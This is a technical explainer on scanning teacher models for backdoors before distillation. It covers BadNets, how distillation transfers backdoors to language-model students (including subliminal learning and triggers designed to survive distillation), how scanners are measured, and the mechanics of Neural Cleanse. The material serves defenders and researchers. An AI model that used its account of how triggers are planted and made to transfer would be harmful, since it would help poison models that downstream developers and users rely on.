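# Detecting backdoors in teacher models before distillation

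## Backdoors, distillation and what a scanner has to work with

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, word or phrase, called the trigger. On all other inputs the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. Backdoors are a risk for anyone who uses a model that somebody else trained. This includes developers who use distillation, in which they train a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher, usually because the larger one costs too much to run. A student that imitates a backdoored teacher may inherit the backdoor.

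Suppose a developer finds a teacher with good benchmark scores and a familiar name on Hugging Face, a public repository where anyone can upload a model. The familiar name is weak evidence that the model is safe. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme called TrojAI, considers an attacker who downloads a known model, plants a backdoor in it and uploads the result under a similar name. The threat extends to language models that write software. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models can lead to an attacker's code running on a victim's machine. The developer therefore wants to know whether the teacher has a backdoor before starting distillation.

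A malware scan will not show whether a teacher model has a backdoor in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes this kind of backdoor from malicious code hidden in a model file, which runs when someone loads the file. Malware scanners look for such code, but a file with a backdoor in its weights may contain none.

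### Two backdoors

The standard image example is *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which backdoored a classifier that sorted photographs of US traffic signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, and the target (the label or text that a backdoored model produces when the trigger is present) was "speed limit". With the square in the picture, the model classified 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. Without it, the model's average accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a version trained without the backdoor. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

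A buyer who tested this classifier on clean photographs would find nothing alarming. It was 5.4 points less accurate than a backdoor-free model on speed-limit signs and 2.3 points more accurate on warning signs, but a buyer without such a model to compare against could not notice either difference.

The 90.3% figure is an attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs for which the model outputs the target. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, compute this rate on test inputs from every class except the target class. If the target class is speed-limit signs, for example, a picture of a real speed-limit sign would get that label with or without a sticker.

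In text, the target can be a whole sentence. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) worked with language models that answered normally but replied to prompts containing certain trigger words with one fixed refusal sentence. Two such teachers refused 99% and 100% of triggered prompts. Without the backdoor, the original models refused 0% and 1.5% of the same prompts. Scoring is less clear-cut than with traffic signs because someone must decide what counts as a refusal. The researchers had another language model decide, and counted exact matches separately. The target need not be harmful. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), for example, a fixed sequence of trigger words makes a model continue English prompts in French or German.

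Backdoors are easy to confuse with adversarial examples, which are inputs slightly altered to make an ordinary model err. Wang, Yao and colleagues describe two differences in *Neural Cleanse*. A backdoor trigger works on arbitrary inputs, whereas an adversarial alteration is tailored to one image and fails on others. A backdoor also requires tampering with the model, which an adversarial example does not. The distinction is not always clear, because some adversarial alterations work across many images, and Reese and colleagues found that models often learn exploitable shortcuts from innocent data, such as associating cows with grass. A pattern that works like a planted trigger but was not planted is called a natural trigger, and it can lead a scanner to flag a model that no one has tampered with.

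### How a student learns from a teacher

Every form of distillation needs a transfer corpus, the inputs the developer gives the teacher to produce the student's training material. The forms differ in what the developer records from the teacher.

The simplest record is the teacher's final answer, such as a label for each image or a written reply to each prompt. The student trains on those answers as if they were correct. This requires only the ability to query the teacher.

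Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities instead, because the probabilities of wrong answers also carry information. A teacher is very unlikely to mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still many times more likely than mistaking it for a carrot, and the ratio reflects how the teacher generalises. Since such probabilities are often too small to influence training, Hinton and colleagues divide the network's raw output scores, its logits, by a number T called the temperature before converting them to probabilities. For example, if the logits for "stop", "speed limit" and "warning" are 6, 2 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.98, 0.018 and 0.002 at T = 1. At T = 4 they are about 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, so the two less likely classes have much more influence on the student's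 training.

The usual training loss adds two terms. In the notation of *Knowledge distillation across teacher architectures for compact diabetic retinopathy grading* (2026), a recent medical application, it is

L = α · CE(student, correct label) + (1 − α) · T² · KL(teacher ‖ student)

CE is cross-entropy, which is large when the student gives the correct label a low probability. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models' softened probabilities match and grows as they differ more. Raising the temperature weakens the second term's influence on training, and the factor T² offsets this. The weight α sets how much the correct labels count. It is 0.3 in the main experiments of the diabetic retinopathy paper, so 70% of the weight falls on agreement with the teacher. When a developer trains a language model only on a teacher's replies, the loss includes no independent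 correct answer.

A developer can also train the student to match the teacher's features, which are the intermediate values the teacher computes before producing its answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation* (Mansourian, Ahmadi et al., 2025) defines the feature-matching loss as a measure of the difference between Φₜ(Fₜ) and Φₛ(Fₛ), where Fₜ and Fₛ are the teacher's and student's features and the functions Φₜ and Φₛ bring them to the same size. Feature matching requires access to the teacher's internal values, which a model hosted behind a web interface does not normally provide.

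Those internal numbers are also called activations, and several detection methods depend on them. A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers from the layer below, multiplies it by a table of weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function. Gu and colleagues write this as aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), where a₀ is the input and aᵢ is the list of activations at layer i. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change with every input. An input's activations are the network's representation of it, and inputs that the network treats alike tend to have similar activations. A backdoor can show up in the activations. In the last convolutional layer of a backdoored sign classifier, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was in the picture.

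A student can acquire behaviour on inputs that are missing from the transfer corpus. Hinton and colleagues removed every image of the digit 3 from a transfer corpus of handwritten digits, and after they corrected a single constant in the student, it classified 98.6% of the 3s in the test set correctly. A corpus without triggers is therefore only weak evidence that the student has no backdoor, although backdoors transfer less readily than digits do. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) reports that existing language-model backdoors do not reliably transfer to the student, and Mansurov and colleagues found that the outcome depends heavily on whether the student matches the teacher's probabilities or only copies its text.

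### What the defender holds

Detection methods differ greatly in what they require, and a developer cannot use a method that requires something they lack, however well it performed in published tests.

| Resource | What it makes possible | Does it come with a download? |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Running the model on any input, reading its activations, searching for triggers by calculus | Yes |
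| A clean set: a small collection of trusted, correctly labelled inputs | Measuring how the model treats normal inputs and altered ones | Seldom in a form to trust, but the developer can often assemble one |
| A trusted reference model | Comparing the suspect's weights or behaviour with a sound model's | Only if the teacher derives from a known model that is itself sound |
| The original training data | Looking for planted examples | Rarely for large models |
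| Query access alone | Observing outputs for chosen inputs | A download gives more; this is the position of someone who rents a hosted teacher |

Guo and colleagues call a defence white-box if it uses the model's weights and activations, and black-box if it uses only inputs and outputs. Someone who downloads a model typically has its weights and a set of clean data, and so can use white-box defences. Wang and colleagues assume the same resources for Neural Cleanse, plus enough computing power to use them. A few methods need less. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, extracts candidate trigger words from the weights of a fine-tuned language model without running it or using any data. The method recovered part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models.

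A scanner may not have the teacher's training data. In 2017, Gu and colleagues wrote that models in repositories typically had associated training and validation sets, but in 2026 Reese and colleagues described visibility into a third party's training data as often limited or entirely absent. Even a published dataset is weak evidence of what the model was trained on, because an attacker can publish a clean version and train on a poisoned one.

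Reese and colleagues found backdoors significantly easier to detect when many suspect models were fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller dataset) from one public model, because a defender can subtract the original weights and examine what changed. Trigger inversion worked better for models trained from scratch, which have no such baseline. This method searches for an input change that makes the model produce one output across many inputs.

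### Model, input or training example

Published detectors answer three different questions, and papers often use the phrase "backdoor detection" for all of them.

Neural Cleanse tests whether a model contains a backdoor. It takes the model and a set of clean data, applies trigger inversion to each label in turn, and returns a yes or no along with the suspected target label.

Most methods that look for outliers in activations try to detect whether a particular input carries a trigger. They compare a new input's activations with those of clean inputs and flag the input if its activations are far from the clean ones.

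Some defences check whether individual training examples are poisoned, meaning that they carry the trigger and the attacker's target. The spectral signatures method looks for the trace that poisoned examples leave in the main direction of variation of a class's activations, and returns a list of suspect examples. This requires access to the training set, so Guo and colleagues confine defences of this kind to cases where the defender controls the training.

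Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. An excellent input filter may still be unable to tell whether a newly downloaded teacher has a backdoor, because it has not yet received a triggered input to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which simple classifiers trained on activations could detect, with near-perfect scores, that a backdoored language model was about to misbehave, even when their training data contained no trace of the trigger. The classifiers did not identify the trigger. Similarly, poisoned examples in a dataset show that somebody attempted an attack, but not whether a given model acquired the backdoor.

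The first question for a developer who has just downloaded a teacher model is whether it has a backdoor. Whether any inputs contain a trigger matters later, when the developer assembles the transfer corpus, because a triggered prompt would put the backdoor's target output directly into the student's training data.

### Measuring a scanner

Most scanners produce a score, where higher means more suspicious, and flag anything above a threshold. For example, a scanner might give four backdoored models scores of 9, 8, 6 and 3, and five clean models scores of 7, 4, 2, 1 and 1. With a threshold of 5, it flags three of the four backdoored models, or 75%. It also flags one of the five clean models, so its false alarm rate, the share of clean items it flags, is 20%. Raising the threshold to 7.5 removes the false alarm but lowers the share of backdoored models found to 50%. Lowering it to 2.5 flags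 all four backdoored models but raises the false alarm rate to 40%.

A method's coverage consists of the share of backdoors it finds and the range of backdoors it can find at all. No single percentage expresses that range. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner for language models that extracts memorised poisoned examples and reconstructs triggers from them. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner mainly suits fixed triggers and may miss those that vary or depend on context. A high detection rate on fixed triggers therefore does not measure how well it finds other kinds.

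Researchers can compare scanners without choosing a threshold by reporting the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the share of backdoored models found against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. In the example, four backdoored models and five clean ones make 20 pairs. The backdoored models with scores of 9 and 8 outrank all five clean models, the one with 6 outranks four, and the one with 3 outranks three. The backdoored model therefore scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.85. Random guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

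TrojAI built 19,264 test models, about half of them backdoored, and first scored detectors with a measure that heavily penalised confident mistakes. Reese and colleagues report that research teams then spent much of their effort adjusting their stated probabilities, and the programme switched to AUC. AUC suited a contest among detectors, but it measures only how well a scanner ranks a collection of models. The developer has one teacher with one score, and needs a threshold to decide whether that score indicates a backdoor. The threshold has to come from scanning other models known to be clean, preferably of the same architecture and trained for the same task.

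## Which teacher backdoors reach the student

In principle, most teacher backdoors should never reach a student, because the student learns only from what the teacher produces on the transfer corpus. Attackers usually choose a rare trigger, such as a nonsense word, so that nobody sets off the backdoor by accident. If no prompt in the corpus contains the trigger, the teacher never produces the target, and the student has no examples of it to learn from.

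The argument assumes that the trigger is absent from the corpus and that the backdoored teacher treats every prompt in the corpus exactly as a clean teacher would. The second condition is harder to meet when the student matches probabilities than when it copies text, because planting a backdoor changes the teacher's weights, which can shift its probabilities slightly even on prompts without the trigger. Suppose a clean teacher starts its reply to a harmless question with "Sure" with probability 0.95 and "Sorry" with probability 0.01, while a backdoored teacher's probabilities are 0.93 and 0.03. Both will almost always write "Sure", so their written replies look alike, but a student that matches probabilities trains on the raised probability of "Sorry" at every such prompt.

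### Rare triggers and clean prompts

*Pay Attention to the Triggers* tested the argument on six backdoored Llama 2 language models. Five came from a public benchmark, and the creators of the sixth had uploaded it to Hugging Face. Each model's trigger made it comply with harmful requests. The researchers distilled each teacher into a clean Llama 2 model by matching probabilities on Alpaca, a popular public set of instructions. They then gave teachers and students 300 harmful requests, with and without the trigger, and a language model judged the replies. The table shows the percentage of harmful replies.

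| Trigger | Teacher, with trigger | Teacher, without | Student, with trigger | Student, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rare word | 23.3 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| Any one of several words | 10.3 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Several words together | 36.7 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| A phrase giving the year | 21.0 | 4.7 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| Mention of a certain company | 19.3 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| A word at the end of the prompt | 93.3 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

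Every student gave harmful replies less than 6% of the time, and the trigger raised that rate by at most 3 percentage points. The researchers attribute this, as above, to the rarity of the trigger words, which appear in at most about 1% of Alpaca's instructions.

Five of the six teachers had weak backdoors that worked on fewer than 40% of requests, so there was little to pass on to their students. The sixth is better evidence that these backdoors don't survive distillation, because the attack success rate fell from 93.3% in the teacher to 2.0% in the student. But that teacher also gave harmful replies to 12.7% of requests without the trigger, which a developer might well have noticed. None of the six attacks was designed with distillation in mind, and the researchers warn that the attacks' failure could create "a false sense of security". A backdoor that the researchers designed to survive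 distillation reached students with attack success rates of up to about 60%, even when the distillation prompts were clean.

Backdoors with rare triggers sometimes transfer to the student. Mansurov and colleagues trained every student on the same 3,000 clean prompts and varied only what it copied from its teacher. Averaged over four students and four triggers, students that copied the teacher's text refused 1.3% of triggered prompts, compared with 2.2% before distillation. Students that matched the teacher's probabilities refused 31.0%. The highest rate, 85.5%, came from a trigger designed for distillation. However, a Gemma student the same size as its teacher also refused 41.5–46% of prompts that contained a rare nonsense word or one of two five-digit numbers, compared with 4–5.5% before distillation.

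The nonsense word was the same one that gave 0.7% in the first row of the table. Neither experiment isolates the cause of the difference in results, because the two used different models and targets, and the refusing teachers had much stronger backdoors. The target could matter because a model that already refuses some requests may be easier to train to refuse others than to comply with harmful ones.

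The measured attack success rate also depends on the scoring method. When Mansurov and colleagues searched for the teacher's exact refusal sentence, the rate was 0% for every student, including the one that a judge model scored at 85.5%. The students had learned to refuse in their own words. One declined to write a database query because, it said, the trigger word was not valid in the query language. A developer could easily mistake such a reply for sensible input checking.

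### Training data with no trace of the backdoor

Students can also acquire a backdoor from data unrelated to it. Researchers call the general effect subliminal learning. For example, if a teacher with a preference for owls generates lists of numbers, a student trained on those lists acquires the preference.

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested whether a backdoor can spread from teacher to student through unrelated data. They trained teachers to answer in French when a question contained a female name and in English otherwise. The teachers then continued lists of numbers, and students learned to match the teachers' probabilities on about 90,000 of these lists, which contained no names and no French. The students answered in French on 23.5% of questions with a female name, compared with 95.5% for the teachers, and on none of the questions with a male name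 or no name. They also answered in French on 20.2% of questions with female names that the teachers had never seen in training, so they had learned a general rule about when to switch language.

This result shows that a student can learn a trigger it has never seen, but the effect is fragile. In three repetitions, the rate of French answers was 15.0%, 16.8% and 38.8%. The teacher and students came from the same base model, and the students trained by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. The backdoor transferred well when both models had corrections only in their attention layers, the parts that relate words to one another. When both had same-sized corrections in the other layers too, the rate never exceeded 1.0%. A student that saw only the written numbers, without the probabilities, needed 4.5 million lists to reach 8.5%.

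In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), Feng, Springer and colleagues repeated the French experiment with corrections of different sizes. Small corrections transferred the backdoor best, although the very smallest did worse. Training all the weights, as many developers do, transferred nothing at any learning rate. Feng and colleagues nevertheless dispute the earlier conclusion of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that the whole phenomenon is a by-product of LoRA. They found that a simple preference, such as a favourite animal, also passes to fully trained students if there is enough data, which in one case meant a million number lists. They did not test the backdoor with that much data, so full training is not a proven safeguard.

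A student from a different model family than its teacher is probably safer. Dubiński and colleagues found that letter-counting skill passed between copies of one model but not to a model from another family. Preferences depend less on a shared origin. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that they pass between small models that started from different random weights, and Feng and colleagues found weak transfer from a Qwen teacher to a Llama student. None of these cross-model tests involved a backdoor.

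In a small, informal experiment, by contrast, a weak version of the teacher's backdoor behaviour transferred to the students and appeared with or without the trigger. The teacher, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, talked about owls when a prompt began with the word "mango". The students trained on its replies to prompts without that word, after a filter had removed replies that mentioned owls or mangoes. They named the owl as their favourite animal more often than control students did, but "mango" did not increase the rate.

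If this were reliable, a defender could expose a backdoor without knowing its trigger by training a disposable student on the teacher's outputs and checking it for unusual behavior. The evidence is very thin. It comes from four students, one base model and one target, and the owl rate varied widely across irrelevant test words. Before filtering, some of the teacher's untriggered replies also mentioned owls openly, so the backdoor was poorly hidden. The French students, by contrast, never used French without a female name.

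### Selectivity

The owl and French experiments show that a student can learn the target behavior without learning the trigger. An attack success rate alone does not show whether a student responds to one particular string or to anything unusual. Mansurov and colleagues compared triggered prompts only with clean ones, so some of their students may have learned to refuse any odd-looking prompt.

Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, separate these cases with a measure called selectivity. It is the rate at which a model produces the target when the exact trigger is present, minus its average rate for similar strings that should have no effect:

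S = A − (C₁ + C₂ + C₃ + C₄ + C₅ + C₆) / 6

A is the rate for the trigger, the string "tq". C₁ to C₆ are the rates for six control strings of the same length, such as "zx" and "qv". Selectivity is 1 when the model always responds to the trigger and never to the controls, and 0 when the trigger works no better than the controls.

The researchers planted backdoors in teachers from three families, Qwen, Llama and Gemma, with a fixed refusal as the target. In some teachers the trigger appeared at a random point between words, and in others at the end of the instruction. They trained three teachers for each combination and distilled each into a smaller model of the same family, using both the teacher's text and its probabilities. The transfer corpus had 3,000 prompts, 150 of which (5%) contained the trigger. They tested every model on 120 new instructions, each with the trigger, with each control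 string and with nothing added.

The Qwen teachers with a randomly placed trigger refused 96% of prompts with the trigger and 51% of prompts with a control string, a selectivity of 0.96 − 0.51 = 0.45. Their students refused 16% and 19%, a selectivity of −0.03. The students refused somewhat more than they should have, but the trigger did not make them refuse more often than the control string did. Without the control, the 16% could be mistaken for a weak backdoor that had survived.

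The table gives averages for all six combinations. Its last column is for comparison students that trained on the same prompts without a teacher.

| Family and trigger position | Teacher: trigger / controls (%) | Student: trigger / controls (%) | Student's selectivity | Selectivity without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random | 96.3 / 51.4 | 16.1 / 18.6 | −0.026 | −0.012 |
| Qwen, end | 99.5 / 99.0 | 95.0 / 43.7 | 0.513 | 0.013 |
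| Llama, random | 99.5 / 38.3 | 47.4 / 28.4 | 0.190 | 0.030 |
| Llama, end | 100.0 / 70.6 | 96.9 / 5.8 | 0.910 | 0.886 |
| Gemma, random | 99.9 / 14.1 | 79.2 / 25.5 | 0.537 | 0.098 |
| Gemma, end | 99.7 / 13.1 | 97.4 / 16.9 | 0.805 | 0.771 |

When the trigger was placed at random, all nine students were less selective than their teachers, though for different reasons. The backdoor failed to transfer to the Qwen students, while the Gemma students still responded to most triggered prompts but also to more of the controls. When the trigger was at the end, the Qwen and Llama students were more selective than their teachers. The Qwen teachers had refused almost any prompt that ended in a stray two-letter string, but their students refused fewer than half of the prompts with the wrong string.

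### Learning the backdoor from the data

A student can become more selective than its teacher only if it learns the trigger from something other than the teacher's own behavior. Here, that source was the 150 triggered prompts paired with the fixed refusal. Comparison students trained on these examples and on human-written replies to the clean prompts. In Llama and Gemma, they learned a trigger at the end of the prompt almost as well as the distilled students did. The three Llama teachers had selectivities between 0.09 and 0.61, yet all their students ended up near 0.91.

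Sumit and colleagues suggest that a trigger at the end is easy to learn because it always appears in the same place, while a randomly placed one appears in 150 different contexts, so a small student needs the teacher's help to pick it out. This explanation fits the large gap between Gemma students with and without a teacher when placement was random, but the experiment does not establish it.

The Qwen student, the smallest at half a billion parameters, needed a teacher to learn the backdoor even when the trigger came at the end. Most of the teacher's help came through its text, since students that copied the text without matching probabilities reached a selectivity of 0.398, about three quarters of the way from the comparison students to the fully distilled ones. The text-copying and comparison students saw the same refusal on the triggered prompts, so the difference between them must come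 from the 2,850 clean replies. The researchers think replies from a related model are easier to imitate than human writing, which may leave the student more capacity to learn the few poisoned examples.

The data also determined where in a prompt the trigger worked. Gemma teachers trained with the trigger at the end of prompts still refused 44%, 84% and 89% of prompts when it was in the middle. Their students refused only 10% to 14% of prompts with the trigger in the middle, but 85% to 88% with it at the end. Someone who tested only the middle position would wrongly conclude that distillation had nearly removed the backdoor.

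### How much exposure is enough

When the transfer corpus contained no triggered prompts, Sumit and colleagues measured selectivities within 0.004 of zero for every family and placement. This supports the original argument, but they counted only replies that began with the exact refusal, and Mansurov and colleagues had found that such scoring can miss a backdoor completely. Mansurov and colleagues counted paraphrased refusals too but, unlike Sumit and colleagues, used no control strings. It therefore remains unsettled whether, for refusals, a rare trigger can pass selectively through clean prompts.

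When the trigger came at the end of the prompt, 60 triggered prompts out of 3,000 had almost no effect on Qwen students, but 150 raised their refusal rate on triggered prompts to 95%. Doubling that number to 300 changed little. Because the corpus size was fixed, it is unclear whether the effect depends on the number of triggered prompts or on their share of the corpus. If it depends on the number, 150 prompts in a corpus of a million could be enough, and a developer would be unlikely to notice them by reading samples.

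On-policy distillation needs less exposure to the trigger. In this method, the student writes its own replies and the teacher supplies probabilities for each next word. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (Fu, Zheng et al., 2026) found that students reached attack success rates of 31.7% to 71.7% when 0.5% of the prompts contained the trigger. At 2%, one Llama student reached 89.2%, compared with 56.7% for a student that copied fixed text from the same teacher and 61.7% for one that matched the teacher's probabilities on that text. The on-policy student also gave harmful replies to 15.8% of prompts without the trigger, so its backdoor was less well hidden.

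The student did not need to produce the target during training. The pattern persisted when Fu and colleagues discarded every harmful reply the student wrote, before the teacher could supply probabilities for it. They also gave the student the average of the teacher's log-probabilities for matching triggered and clean prompts. This removed the difference between the two cases, and the backdoor almost disappeared. The backdoor had reached the student through the teacher's probabilities on triggered prompts, even when the replies were harmless.

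### Which triggers a scanner most needs to find

Triggers that appear in the transfer corpus are the most likely to reach a student. They include infrequent but ordinary words, like the ones Fu and colleagues used, common topics, and stock phrases. Many published tests of scanners use nonsense strings, which are the least likely to occur in ordinary prompts, so their detection rates may not hold for ordinary words. Unlike other users of the teacher, the developer can search the transfer corpus for frequent words and phrases, which are sensible candidates to test on the teacher first.

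Rare triggers become important when outsiders can contribute to the corpus, for example when a developer collects prompts from the web. If outsiders can supply the replies too, the student may acquire a backdoor even if the teacher is clean.

A scanner can sometimes detect a backdoor without recovering the exact trigger. The Qwen teachers with a trigger at the end refused nearly every prompt that ended in a control string (one that was not the trigger), so almost any such string would have revealed the backdoor. Their students responded to control strings less than half as often, and the Llama students hardly responded to them at all. In these cases the backdoor was easier to find by chance in the teacher than in the student, which is a reason to scan before distilling.

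The low transfer rates of well-known backdoors are weak reassurance for a developer who skips that scan. Most of those backdoors were built to stay hidden in one model, so their failure to reach students is little evidence of what an attacker who expects distillation could achieve. Copying only text from a clean corpus appears to lower the risk considerably, but the protection weakens if the corpus contains triggered prompts. With such prompts included, the Qwen students that copied only text still refused 62% of prompts with the trigger at the end.

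## Neural Cleanse: searching for the smallest trigger

Neural Cleanse (Wang et al., 2019) applies trigger inversion to each label of an image classifier, looking for the smallest change that makes the model give that label to almost any picture. A label that needs a much smaller change than the rest is probably the target of a backdoor. Researchers still use the method as a routine check. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), for example, ran a version of it on backdoored image models.

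### The shortcut

A single alteration that makes a clean traffic-sign classifier label every picture "speed limit" has to cover much of the picture, because it must outweigh everything that marks one picture as a stop sign and another as a warning sign. In a backdoored model, a small sticker is enough, because the attacker has trained the model to respond to the sticker whatever else the picture contains. Wang and colleagues describe the trigger as a shortcut from every other label to the target label.

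They state the idea as an inequality. Let δ(i) be the size of the smallest change that moves pictures of every other class into label i. Let t be the target label and |T| the size of the attacker's trigger. Then, for every label i other than t,

δ(t) ≤ |T| ≪ δ(i)

The smallest change that moves every picture into the target label, δ(t), cannot be larger than the attacker's trigger, |T|, because the trigger already does this. The claim that |T| is far smaller than δ(i) is an assumption, which holds if attackers keep their triggers small to avoid notice and if ordinary labels are hard to reach with a single alteration. This assumption fails when the trigger is large, and δ(t) can be larger than |T| when the trigger works on only some classes.

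Checking whether the model's ordinary mistakes lean towards one label would take less compute. Wang and colleagues tried this, and it consistently missed the backdoor in their traffic-sign model.

### The search

Neural Cleanse describes a candidate trigger with two tables of numbers. The pattern, Δ, is a full-sized picture that holds the trigger's colours. The mask, m, has one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original picture at that point. Applying the trigger to a picture x gives a new picture x′:

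x′(i, j, c) = (1 − m(i, j)) · x(i, j, c) + m(i, j) · Δ(i, j, c)

Here i and j are the pixel's row and column, and c is the colour channel (red, green or blue). A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel unchanged, and a value of 1 replaces it with the pattern's pixel. If a pixel's red value is 100, the pattern's red value is 250 and the mask value is 0.2, the new red value is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 250 = 130.

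A real sticker replaces pixels completely, so a mask of zeros and ones would be enough to describe it. Neural Cleanse also allows values in between so that it can change the mask by tiny amounts and calculate how each change would affect the model's output. It then adjusts the mask and pattern step by step in the direction that helps most. Ordinary training works the same way, except that it adjusts the model's weights, which stay fixed here.

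The size of a trigger is the sum of its mask values, known as the L1 norm. A solid 4 × 4 square has a size of 16, and so do 32 half-replaced pixels. To test label y, the search looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

CE(f(x′), y) + λ · |m|

over the clean pictures. f(x′) is the model's output for the altered picture, and CE is the cross-entropy, as in the distillation loss. This term rewards triggers that work. The other term, the size |m| multiplied by a weight λ, rewards small ones.

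The result depends heavily on λ. If λ is too low, the trigger spreads over pixels it does not need, and if it is too high, the trigger shrinks until it no longer works. Neural Cleanse therefore adjusts λ during the search, aiming for the smallest trigger that still works on at least 99% of the clean pictures. In the search program, *visualizer.py* (Wang, 2018), λ starts at zero, so the program first looks for a working trigger of any size. Once the success rate has stayed at 99% or more for 10 rounds in a row, the program sets λ to a preset value. It then multiplies λ by 1.5 after every 10 successful rounds in a row and divides it by about 1.84 after every 10 unsuccessful ones. As a result, the trigger shrinks until it begins to fail, recovers, and shrinks again. The program keeps the smallest mask that has met the 99% standard. It stops early once it has both raised and lowered λ and 20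 rounds in a row have failed to shrink that mask by more than 1%.

The program repeats the search for every label, so a model with 43 labels yields 43 triggers. Their sizes are comparable because each trigger has to reach the same minimum success rate. With a fixed λ, one label's trigger might be small only because it works less well than the others.

Some versions of the method omit this precaution. *Poison-then-Hide* used a fixed weight of 0.02 and ended the search for a class after 300 steps, or sooner if the model's average confidence in that class reached 99%. It also added a small penalty for ragged masks. Results reported for "Neural Cleanse" in two different papers may therefore come from noticeably different tests.

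### The outlier test

The remaining task is to decide whether the smallest trigger is suspiciously small. Counting how many standard deviations it lies below the mean can understate how unusual it is, because the outlier itself pulls the mean down and inflates the standard deviation. Suppose a model has seven labels, and their triggers have sizes of 10, 56, 60, 62, 64, 68 and 72. The mean is 56 and the standard deviation is about 21, so the trigger of size 10 is only 2.2 standard deviations below the mean.

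Neural Cleanse uses medians, which a few extreme values hardly affect. The median size here is 62. The seven sizes differ from it by 52, 6, 2, 0, 2, 6 and 10, and the median of those differences is 6. This figure is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. In a normal distribution the MAD is about 0.67 standard deviations, so multiplying it by 1.4826 puts it on the same scale as a standard deviation. The anomaly index of a label is then

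|size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

For the trigger of size 10, the index is 52 / 8.9, or 5.8. Neural Cleanse flags any label whose index exceeds 2 and whose trigger is smaller than the median. An unusually large trigger only means that the label is hard to reach. To get one figure for a whole model, researchers take the index of the label with the smallest trigger, as *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) does.

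Wang and colleagues provide a backdoored traffic-sign model with their code and report the result of scanning it. The median trigger size is 64.5, the scaled deviation (1.4826 × MAD) is 13.2, and the trigger for label 33 has a size of 16.1. The index for label 33 is (64.5 − 16.1) / 13.2, or 3.65 with unrounded figures. The program flags only label 33, though in this model it would have flagged any label with a trigger smaller than about 38.

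The index has a ceiling, because no trigger can be smaller than zero. The ceiling is the median size divided by the scaled deviation. In this example it is 64.5 / 13.2, or 4.87 using unrounded values, so 3.65 is three quarters of the highest possible score. When the scaled deviation exceeds half the median, the ceiling is below 2 and Neural Cleanse cannot flag any label. If the scaled deviation here had been 33, even a one-pixel backdoor would have passed as clean. Interpreting a teacher's index therefore requires the median and the deviation too, because a score of 1.5 is much weaker evidence of a clean model when the ceiling is 1.9 than when it is 5.

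The threshold of 2 is a rule of thumb that suited the clean models Wang and colleagues scanned. They reason that, if the trigger sizes follow a normal distribution, a label with an index above 2 has a greater than 95% probability of being an outlier. But about 2.3% of values in a normal distribution lie more than two standard deviations below the mean, which would be about one label in a clean model with 43 labels and about 29 in a clean model with 1,283. The clean models they scanned had no labels that far below the mean, so the trigger sizes cannot have followed a normal distribution closely. The 95% is also not the probability that a flagged model has a backdoor.

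Outliers are also harder to detect reliably in models with few labels. Jones (2019), in *A note on detecting statistical outliers in psychophysical data*, compared eight outlier rules on simulated results from perception experiments. The rule based on the MAD was among the best overall, but with samples of eight it raised more false alarms when there were few or no real outliers. A handwritten-digit classifier has only ten labels, so its sample is nearly as small. The rule also assumes that values spread evenly on both sides of the median. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that trigger sizes may not, but they cite statistical work in which the MAD coped with lopsided data.

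### Six backdoored models

Wang and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored models. They made four with the BadNets attack: a digit classifier, a classifier of 43 German traffic signs, and two face recognisers, one for 65 people (PubFig) and one for 1,283 (YouTube Face). The trigger in each was a small white square in the bottom right corner. The other two models recognised 2,622 people and came from the researchers who developed the Trojan Attack. Their triggers, a square and a watermark, covered 7% of the picture. All six backdoors had attack success rates above 97%.

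Every backdoored model had an anomaly index above 3, and every clean counterpart had one below 2. But the two Trojan Attack models derive from the same clean original, so there were only five different clean models. A scanner that wrongly flags 45% of clean models would still correctly clear all five about one time in twenty.

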